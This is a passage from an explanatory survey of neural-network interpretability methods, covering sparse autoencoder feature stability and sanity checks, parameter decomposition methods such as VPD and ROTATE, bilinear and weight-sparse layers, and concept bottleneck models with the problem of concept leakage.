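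A better test may be whether a feature recurs when researchers retrain the SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs from different random starting weights on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Many features recurred for the trained model and few for the random one, even though descriptions of the random model's features could score well. So the random-network result seems to be a serious objection to description scores but a much weaker one to SAEs.

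### Random directions that score well

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead.

They began with artificial activations, for which they knew the true features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers made from about 20 active features out of 3,200. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity target. When all the features were equally common, the TopK type recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of them found 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match.

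In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types then explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

The second experiment used real activations from Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features and restricted what some of the SAEs could learn. One version kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at or above 0.8. A third version froze the encoder.

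The soft-frozen SAEs scored close to the normal ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity, and 0.69 against 0.72 on finding a given concept, such as positive sentiment, with a single feature. On changing one fact about a subject without changing others, such as the country Paris is in but not its language, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

"Soft-frozen" directions can still learn a lot, though, so they are not random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In one comparison, a normal SAE explained 85% of the variance, a soft-frozen one 79%, and a fully frozen one 58%. Full freezing also lowered the editing score from about 0.73 to around 0.6. But fully frozen directions did as well as trained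 ones at finding concepts in at least one setting, probably because some of 73,728 random directions will fit almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method, and they didn't test transcoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audits SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and advises against using two of its metrics at all.

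### Features that change from run to run

Training starts from random weights, and different starts can lead to different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs twice on the same activations in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them, and two smaller SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42%.

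Some of the unmatched features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

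Gerasimov and colleagues examined the unstable features using 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. Comparing only decoder directions, they found that a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs on average. Roughly half of the features recurred in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth recurred in at most 5%. Removing some of the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things. 39% of their descriptions contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

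The unstable features were more reproducible as a group than individually. They tended to lie in the same region of the activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. The days of the week are ambiguous in the same way, because they share a plane and many pairs of directions span the same plane. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the ordinary features in almost every run and the other 20 in about a quarter of runs.

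This is a good defence of the stable features, which seem to contribute the most, but it doesn't help someone with a single SAE who wants to know whether a particular feature is stable. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that they could often predict this from one run. Surprisingly, features whose directions lay close to many others were more likely to recur in other runs than isolated ones.

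Training choices also affect how consistently SAEs find the same features. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia 70M, 64% of features recurred in all three runs when the SAE kept 64 codes per token, 56% when it kept 128 and only 3% when it kept 256. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reconstruction quality of the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched that SAE's features. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction looks good may therefore stop long before the features have settled.

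### Features that split

The size of the dictionary also changes what the features are. Bricken and colleagues' smallest SAE, with 512 features, had one feature for base64. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The researchers call this feature splitting. In one of their larger dictionaries, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

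Splitting could be useful, with a small dictionary serving as a summary and a large one filling in the detail. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries approximate by merging similar ones. But features can merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so the splits don't form a neat tree. If each increase in size replaced the old features with new ones, it would be hard to tell which of them belonged to the model.

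Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most developed reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a long list, and prove that under certain conditions an SAE recovers the most common ones, with larger SAEs recovering more of the list. They illustrate this with someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement. A single word for the pair is efficient until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which requires a second word meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are then more efficient.

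The theory predicts that many features in a small SAE will also appear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this using SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into lists of numbers. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. With PCA, usually none of the directions were shared, and at most 15% were.

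A more surprising prediction is that broad features lost to splitting should eventually return alongside the narrow ones. This happened in some cases. In three hierarchies, including geography and animal species, the SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 features best recovered every level.

These results are evidence against the view that features keep splitting forever without reaching a fixed set. They don't prove that atomic features exist, and Peng and colleagues haven't yet shown the same for the inner layers of a chatbot. The theory also holds only if the sparsity setting is suitable and the features don't always occur together.

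### Features that miss their own examples

A feature can seem to have a clear meaning and still fail to activate on inputs that fit its description. The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose "mathematics" and "algebra" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and every text about algebra contains both. Representing such a text with two separate features takes codes that add up to 2, while a single feature halfway between them needs a code of only 1.41. The SAE therefore lowers the penalty if its algebra feature also covers mathematics, and the general mathematics feature then doesn't activate on algebra texts. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone using the mathematics feature to find mathematical texts would miss the ones about algebra.

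In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how common such gaps are. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, without describing the feature, and asked it for ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, they found 1,347 features with near-perfect interpretability scores. Of these, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer.

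To check whether the new passages were bad imitations, human annotators, one of them an author, compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, and 83% of the passages that had activated it. The imitations therefore seem fair.

Only about 6% of the clear features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. But Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the features at this size because they were too rare or needed more context than a short passage provides, and the excluded features may well be less sensitive. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Peng and colleagues' results are a reason to train larger SAEs, but the lower average sensitivity is a concern for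 auditors who need a feature to catch every case.

### What a good feature would have to show

Bricken and colleagues' detailed case for what they call the Arabic script feature shows the kind of evidence needed. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with a simple test for Arabic characters. It missed some cases, such as the prefix "al-", which another feature covered.

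The feature also affected the model's output as its name suggests. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value made the model produce Arabic text. This is strong evidence because the SAE was trained only on the neurons' activations, not on their effects on the output. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of languages, so the SAE had found something that single neurons didn't show. In a second language model, trained from a different random start, another SAE found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first.

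The later studies suggest further checks. The feature should recur when someone retrains the SAE on the same model, and it should do better than features from a random network or from an SAE with frozen directions. It should also respond to new texts that fit its name, not only to those used to choose it. For a whole dictionary, one can measure how much of the model's behaviour remains when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Bricken and colleagues' 4,096 features preserved 79% of the neurons' contribution to the model's predictions, and their largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

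Researchers have examined few features this thoroughly. Bricken and colleagues chose Arabic script partly because a computer can recognise it from the characters alone, whereas nobody can write an equally simple test for a feature about fantasy games.

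## Splitting the weights into readable parts

Bricken and colleagues showed what activates their Arabic script feature and how it affects the output, but not which of the model's weights detect Arabic script. Activation methods in general describe what a layer represents, but not how its weights compute it. Transcoders come closer to describing the computation, but they imitate the layer with a wider one that has new weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that this makes it hard to know which of the model's own weights to edit, or to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar kinds of text.

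Goodfire published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in May 2026. The method splits a model's weight matrices into simple pieces and learns which pieces are necessary for each input.

### Simple pieces of a matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term before Δ is a rank-one matrix that takes the input's component along the direction v and produces an output along the direction u. Bushnaq and colleagues call these terms subcomponents. Δ is what remains of W after subtracting them, so the full sum always equals W. Subcomponents are like the terms of a singular value decomposition (SVD), but the directions of different subcomponents don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more subcomponents than W has rows or columns.

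Suppose three neurons each read one of the three overlapping features from the earlier example, which share two activations. The neurons' incoming weights are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An SVD of this weight matrix has only two pieces, but VPD can use three, one for each feature. If only feature 1 is present, the neurons compute 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. Removing the piece for feature 2 changes the first −0.5 to 0, so the output after ReLU stays the same. It also stays the same if we remove the piece for feature 3, both pieces, or half of either, so this input needs only the piece for feature 1.

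### How VPD decides which pieces matter

A second network, trained together with the subcomponents, uses the model's activations to assign each one a causal importance, g, at every token. A subcomponent has to stay if its g is 1, but removing it, wholly or partly, shouldn't change the model's output if its g is 0.

VPD tests these values by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask, a number between its g and 1:

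m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In the example, the piece for feature 1 must have a mask of 1, while the other two masks can be anything from 0 to 1. The masked model should give almost the same output probabilities as the original. VPD measures the difference as a KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

There are too many combinations of masks to test them all, so VPD draws some at random and finds others by an adversarial search, which adjusts the masks step by step to do as much damage as possible.

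Sometimes two pieces can be removed together but not singly. For example, if one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone shifts it by 5. VPD counts both as important because it requires the output to be preserved under every combination of removals, including removing just one of them.

A laxer rule that only tested removing all the unimportant pieces at once could count neither piece as important. This could cause errors when someone combined the explanations of several inputs. If another input needs the piece that adds 5 but not the one that subtracts it, a model containing all the pieces listed as important for either input would add 5 to the word's score on the first input, with nothing to cancel it. The laxer rule would even accept a decomposition with one made-up piece per training example, if each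 piece produced the right output on its own. VPD rejects such a decomposition because switching on the pieces made up for other examples would corrupt the output.

Training minimises five losses together:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging masks found |
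| Importance | Marking many subcomponents as important on the same input |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many inputs |
| Remainder | A large Δ |

The phone company's network shows why VPD needs the frequency loss. A single rank-one piece reproduces the network's first matrix, but neurons A and B are never active for the same applicant. Of the 25 possible applicants, 14 activate neuron A, nine activate neuron B and two activate neither. A single piece for both neurons is needed 23 times. Separate pieces are needed 14 and nine times, which is also 23 in total, so the importance loss is the same for both solutions. The frequency loss grows slightly faster than the frequency, so it is lower for separate pieces. If it grew with the square of the frequency, for example, it would be 529 for the single piece and 277 for the separate pieces together.

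VPD is the third method in a series. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) used pieces that span the whole network and, for each input, kept those with the highest estimated influence. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) introduced rank-one pieces and learned importances. VPD added the adversarial search and the frequency loss.

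### Ten thousand pieces of a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which hold about 28 million of those weights, but not the matrix that links tokens to the residual stream. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were live, meaning the model used them at least occasionally. On average, 205 were important at each token.

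The decomposition replaces millions of unlabelled weights with about 10,000 live subcomponents that someone could try to label. Together, these subcomponents still contain at least 15 million numbers, so the decomposed model is still long.

Bushnaq and colleagues then measured how well the model predicts text without the remainder. The last column below shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

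| What stays in the model | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The important pieces give a loss of 3.02, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original model had reached 3.02 after only 8% of its training, so the pieces reproduce much of its basic skill with language but lose much of what it learned later.

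The decomposition also fails under a long adversarial search. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robustness is possible, but they don't aim for perfect robustness, because a strong enough search could exploit random interference between weights even in a good decomposition. They don't know how much robustness is needed before explanations of single inputs can safely be combined.

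VPD showed little feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas transcoders kept producing more features as their dictionaries grew. VPD also needed fewer active pieces than transcoders to reach the same loss, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained and tested on matching objectives.

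Many of the subcomponents have recognisable roles. One in an attention layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matters mainly when "it" or "there" came earlier, as in "there is". Others work across several attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer that each draw on earlier tokens in their own pattern. One pair directs attention to recent tokens across most of a layer's heads, and removing one of the two greatly weakened that attention.

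Bushnaq and colleagues tested how coherent the subcomponents are by showing a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. Once they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders. No people took this test, so it is only indirect evidence that a person would understand the subcomponents.

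### Six pieces or 150

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues needed 150 subcomponents to account for this prediction when it had to hold up under an adversarial search, but only six when the chosen subcomponents just had to work by themselves.

The six pieces are easy to understand. Four carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two recognise a verb that a pronoun often follows. By themselves, the six raise the probability of "her" to 0.895. This is higher than in the full model, which is a reason to be suspicious of the circuit, and an adversarial choice of masks for the omitted pieces pushed the probability below 0.0005. The circuit leaves out parts of the model that favour other words, as well as the parts that suppress them.

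Even the larger circuit is incomplete, since a similar search lowered its probability for "her" to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the larger circuit's two strongest routes, which match the small circuit, but didn't try to explain all 150 pieces.

### Rewriting an emoticon

Changing a piece gives better evidence that it does what its label says. One subcomponent in the third layer is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on colons elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues kept its reading direction and changed its writing direction to point at the token "o". Without further training, the edited model predicted surprised faces in place of other emoticons.

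Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with the fine-tuning method LoRA. LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near emoticons and in other text. With ten examples, LoRA still had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. They chose emoticons because several subcomponents seemed to deal only with them, so other behaviours may be harder to edit. They also used the subcomponent to find LoRA's training examples, so the decomposition helped LoRA too.

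### Decomposing only what a task needs

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computing power, and many questions concern only a small part of what it does. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (ICML workshop, 2026), Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the parts of the weights that the model uses on a chosen set of inputs, and leave everything else in a remainder. The subcomponents have to work without the remainder on the chosen inputs, but the remainder stays switched on for ordinary text.

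The ordinary text is needed because the chosen inputs may not show what a piece does elsewhere. If the second of two activations is always 0 on the chosen inputs, a piece that reads (1, 0) and one that reads (1, 5) behave the same on those inputs but very differently on other text. When Vigouroux and Sharkey left out the ordinary text, removing any of the resulting pieces had large side effects.

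They first returned to the four-layer model and chose CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. Finding 1,638 subcomponents took about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition had required. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was at least 2 on every other language tested.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also studied a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model had learned both endings. Removing the subcomponents specific to one line erased that line's ending with almost no effect on other text. They then swapped the writing directions of two subcomponents, one specific to each line, and the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". The swap worked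 for both pairs of subcomponents they tried.

Training hadn't optimised the pieces for swapping, so this is good evidence that they are real parts of the mechanism. But short memorised phrases are an easy case. If a model produces the same answer in two independent ways, the method may also find only one and leave the other in the remainder. Someone trying to delete that knowledge might then delete only one copy.

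### Reading a neuron through the vocabulary

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits up the weights of one neuron at a time. Its method, ROTATE, starts by scoring every token in the vocabulary against the neuron's weights, as researchers do when they label the pieces of an SVD. If the neuron has several functions, these scores mix them together.

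ROTATE looks for nearby directions whose scores stand out for only a few tokens. It measures this with kurtosis:

average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

Kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve, about 95 if one token in 100 scores 10 and the others score 0, and −2 if half the tokens score 1 and half score −1. ROTATE turns the neuron's weights towards a direction with high kurtosis, with a penalty for turning too far. It then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, for a total of 50 searches. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

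One neuron in Gemma 2 2B responds positively to technical text about negative and positive values, and negatively to phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Its channels include one for "negative" and another for "until", which helps explain why a single neuron responds to both kinds of text. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97% of the channels' leading tokens were outside the top 200 of the neuron's original list, so reading the top of that list would miss most of them.

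Finding the channels requires neither text nor running the model, but naming them requires both. Avrahamy and colleagues gave a language model each channel's leading tokens and best-matching texts and asked for a description. They then had a language model write new texts to fit each description. Depending on the layer, these texts activated the neuron more strongly than neutral texts did for 46 to 71% of channels, compared with 33 to 49% of the sparse autoencoder features matched to the same neurons. Given an input that strongly activated a neuron, another language model picked the right channel description 49 to 60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

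ROTATE therefore explains a good part of what many neurons do, but far from all of it. It searches only for directions that correspond to words, so it will miss neurons that track a token's position or adjust the model's confidence.

### Layers that are easier to analyse

Another approach is to change the network's design so that its weights are easier to analyse. Many language models multiply two weighted sums inside each neuron after applying a fixed rule to one of them. A bilinear layer leaves out the rule. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gives its formula as

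g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If a neuron's weights are (1, 1) in W and (1, −1) in V, it computes

(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂².

The neuron's value rises with the size of the first input and falls with the size of the second, which is hard to see from either set of weights alone. The layer's effect on any single output is a sum of such products, and one symmetric matrix describes that sum exactly. The matrix's eigenvectors break it into squares:

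λ₁(q₁ · x)² + λ₂(q₂ · x)² + …

Here the q's are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the λ's are 1 and −1. The same formula applies to every input, whereas ReLU needs a separate formula for each combination of active neurons.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) found that a few eigenvectors often captured most of the structure and were interpretable, in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. Bilinear layers also performed competitively with standard ones, which makes them attractive for new models, but the method can't explain existing models that use other layers. The formula also covers only one layer at a time, because two bilinear layers in a row produce fourth-degree terms and a transformer has attention between them.

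### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train models in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. For each task they pruned the model, searching for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

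The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

One circuit for closing nested lists estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model leave out the second closing bracket. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Being able to predict an unexpected error in the unpruned model makes the explanation much more convincing than simplicity alone would.

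Most circuits haven't passed such a test. In the February 2026 post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but showed that pruning can also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. Drori invented a nonsense task in which a sentence about a man should continue with "is" and one about a woman with "when". Pruning found a circuit for this task that was over 95% accurate and had about 30 parts, compared with about ten for the sensible version, which uses "he" and "she".

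Some parts also changed their role after pruning. One part of a pruned circuit identified questions, but in the original model its activation didn't distinguish questions from statements.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it wasn't relying on this shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it, and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on these sentences.

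Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. Gao and colleagues replaced the removed parts with averages, while the post's experiments set them to zero. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful. The six-piece circuit for "her" has a similar problem. People who can delete any parts they like can choose deletions whose effects cancel out, and random or adversarial masks make this harder.

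Single weights in sparse models may also be readable without a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for where the predictions changed. A weight passed if, on new text, restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the sampled non-zero weights reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

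These rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does. Still, the gap between the models is good evidence that sparse training makes the weights more readable, and that evidence doesn't depend on the pruning that Drori criticises.

### Faithfulness, cost and size

| Method | Existing models? | Largest model tested | Cost | Main doubt about faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | Yes | 67 million weights | High, and much higher for large models | Fails under a long adversarial search |
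| Targeted decomposition | Yes | 85 million weights outside embeddings | About 7% of VPD's for CSS | May miss duplicate mechanisms |
| ROTATE | Yes | 8 billion weights, a few layers | 4 to 7 GPU-hours per layer | Misses directions unrelated to words |
| Bilinear layers | No | Language models | Training a model with the new layers | Exact for one layer only |
| Sparse training | No | Up to tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary model of equal ability | Pruned circuits can mislead |

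ROTATE needs the least compute to study a fairly large existing model, but it explains neurons separately and doesn't show how they work together. VPD is meant to give a fuller explanation, and includes stricter tests of it. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. They have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. In one example, changing a quotation-mark signal in the sparse model changed which quotation mark the ordinary model produced.

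VPD may have trouble with larger models for reasons other than the compute it needs. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested it on one matrix in Gemma 2 2B. A language model asked to find the odd text out was right 20% of the time with VPD's pieces, no better than guessing, and 62% of the time with pieces from their own method, ASPD. They argue that changes in the model's final output provide too little information about an inner matrix. ASPD instead trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, and links each piece to a feature in the activations. Adding a similar loss to VPD improved its results, though not to ASPD's level.

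This comparison covers only one matrix per model and comes from ASPD's own developers. ASPD also drops some of the requirements that made VPD's pieces trustworthy. Its pieces don't have to add up to the original matrix or pass tests that remove them in every combination, because Cao and colleagues found that such requirements had mixed or harmful effects. They applied ASPD to a model as large as Qwen3-8B, but its pieces are closer to a transcoder's, and they show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach.

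## Models built to decide through named concepts

Bilinear layers and sparse training make a network's weights easier to analyse, but people still have to work out what the parts mean. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), people fix some of the meanings in advance by choosing and naming concepts. The model first predicts these concepts, then computes its output from those predictions alone.

Early versions of this idea were less accurate than ordinary neural networks. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, closed most of the gap. They write the model as f(g(x)), where g turns an input x into a list of concept scores and f turns the scores into an answer. To build one, they take an ordinary network, resize one layer to have one neuron per concept, and add a loss that penalizes wrong concept predictions. Somebody has to label the concepts in the training examples,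 but the finished model needs no labels.

### A robin in the shade

Suppose a model uses three concepts to tell blackbirds from robins. Someone gives it a photo of a robin in deep shade:

| Concept | Score for this photo | Weight for "blackbird" | Weight for "robin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Yellow beak | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Orange breast | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |

"Blackbird" gets 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.4 and "robin" gets 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the model predicts "blackbird". A birdwatcher can see that 1.2 of the 1.4 comes from the wings, and that the orange breast has a score of only 0.3. If she changes that score to 1, "robin" rises to 3 and becomes the prediction. Researchers call such a correction an intervention.

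This design makes the last step readable. Each of the six weights connects a named concept to a named answer, and together they fully determine how the concept scores produce an answer. Koh and colleagues' bird model has 22,400 such weights, one for each pairing of 112 concepts with 200 species, but someone could look up just the 112 for one species.

The table doesn't explain why the orange breast got only 0.3. That number comes from g, an image network with millions of unlabelled weights. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaCT* that this part of a bottleneck model remains uninterpretable. The last step, f, isn't always simple either. Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network for f in their model for grading knee x-rays, and corrections worked less well when they replaced it with a single linear layer.

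### Three ways to train one

In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts while f separately learns to get from the true concept labels to the answer. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both at once to reduce

answer loss + λ × concept loss,

where a small λ favours right answers over right concepts.

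Koh and colleagues compared the three with an ordinary network on naming the species in a photo and on grading arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3. The x-ray task relied on ten concepts, such as bone spurs, that radiologists use for grading.

| Model | Wrong species | Typical error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
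| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on knee x-rays. The sequential model trained on about a quarter of the x-rays did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of them. Bottlenecks also helped when the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of these birds, and the joint model misclassified 48%.

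### Corrections made by a program

Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird model also improved a lot, though only after corrections to several groups of concepts, such as all the wing colours.

A program, not a radiologist or birdwatcher, made these corrections by replacing the model's scores with the labels in the dataset, so the gains show what perfect corrections can achieve. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) stress that the corrections were automated in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, before describing their own studies with skin-disease experts and blackjack players.

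The bird results are also optimistic because of how the concepts were labelled. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". A correction therefore gave the model information about what is typical of the species as well as what was in the photo. The researchers corrected only concepts that were visible in the photo, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

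Independent models gained the most from corrections, because f had learned from true concept labels. One joint model with a small λ got slightly worse at grading knees when given the true concepts, which suggests that its concept scores carried information beyond the concepts they were named after.

### What 0.62 and 0.68 can hide

Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, which are equally common in its data, and its only concept is "black wings". Both birds have them, so the concept is useless for the task. But g gives crows a score of 0.62 and ravens a score of 0.68. Anyone who reads these scores will take them both to mean "probably black wings". Meanwhile f computes

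raven logit − crow logit = 100 × (score − 0.65),

which is −3 for crows and 3 for ravens. The model is right every time, with 95% confidence, and its explanation in each case is that the bird has black wings. This is called leakage.

Joint training rewards giving the two birds slightly different values. If g gave both birds 0.65, the average concept loss would be 0.431 and the answer loss would be 0.693, the same as for guessing. With 0.62 and 0.68, the concept loss rises only to 0.432, while the answer loss falls to 0.049.

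Leakage also ruins corrections. If a person looks at a crow and correctly sets "black wings" to 1, the difference becomes 35 and the model classifies the crow as a raven with near certainty.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the answer that the scores add to the yes-or-no concepts:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

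H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer y, c is the yes-or-no concepts, and ĉ is the scores. In the example, knowing that the wings are black leaves one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

### Evidence that trained models leak

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to tell odd from even handwritten digits through two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". Their model was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a model that used only the concepts.

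This model was trained sequentially, so g learned the concepts without odd or even labels. The scores still leaked information about whether a digit was odd or even, because the score for 4 depends on how much an image looks like a 4. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and f can use that difference to help tell odd from even.

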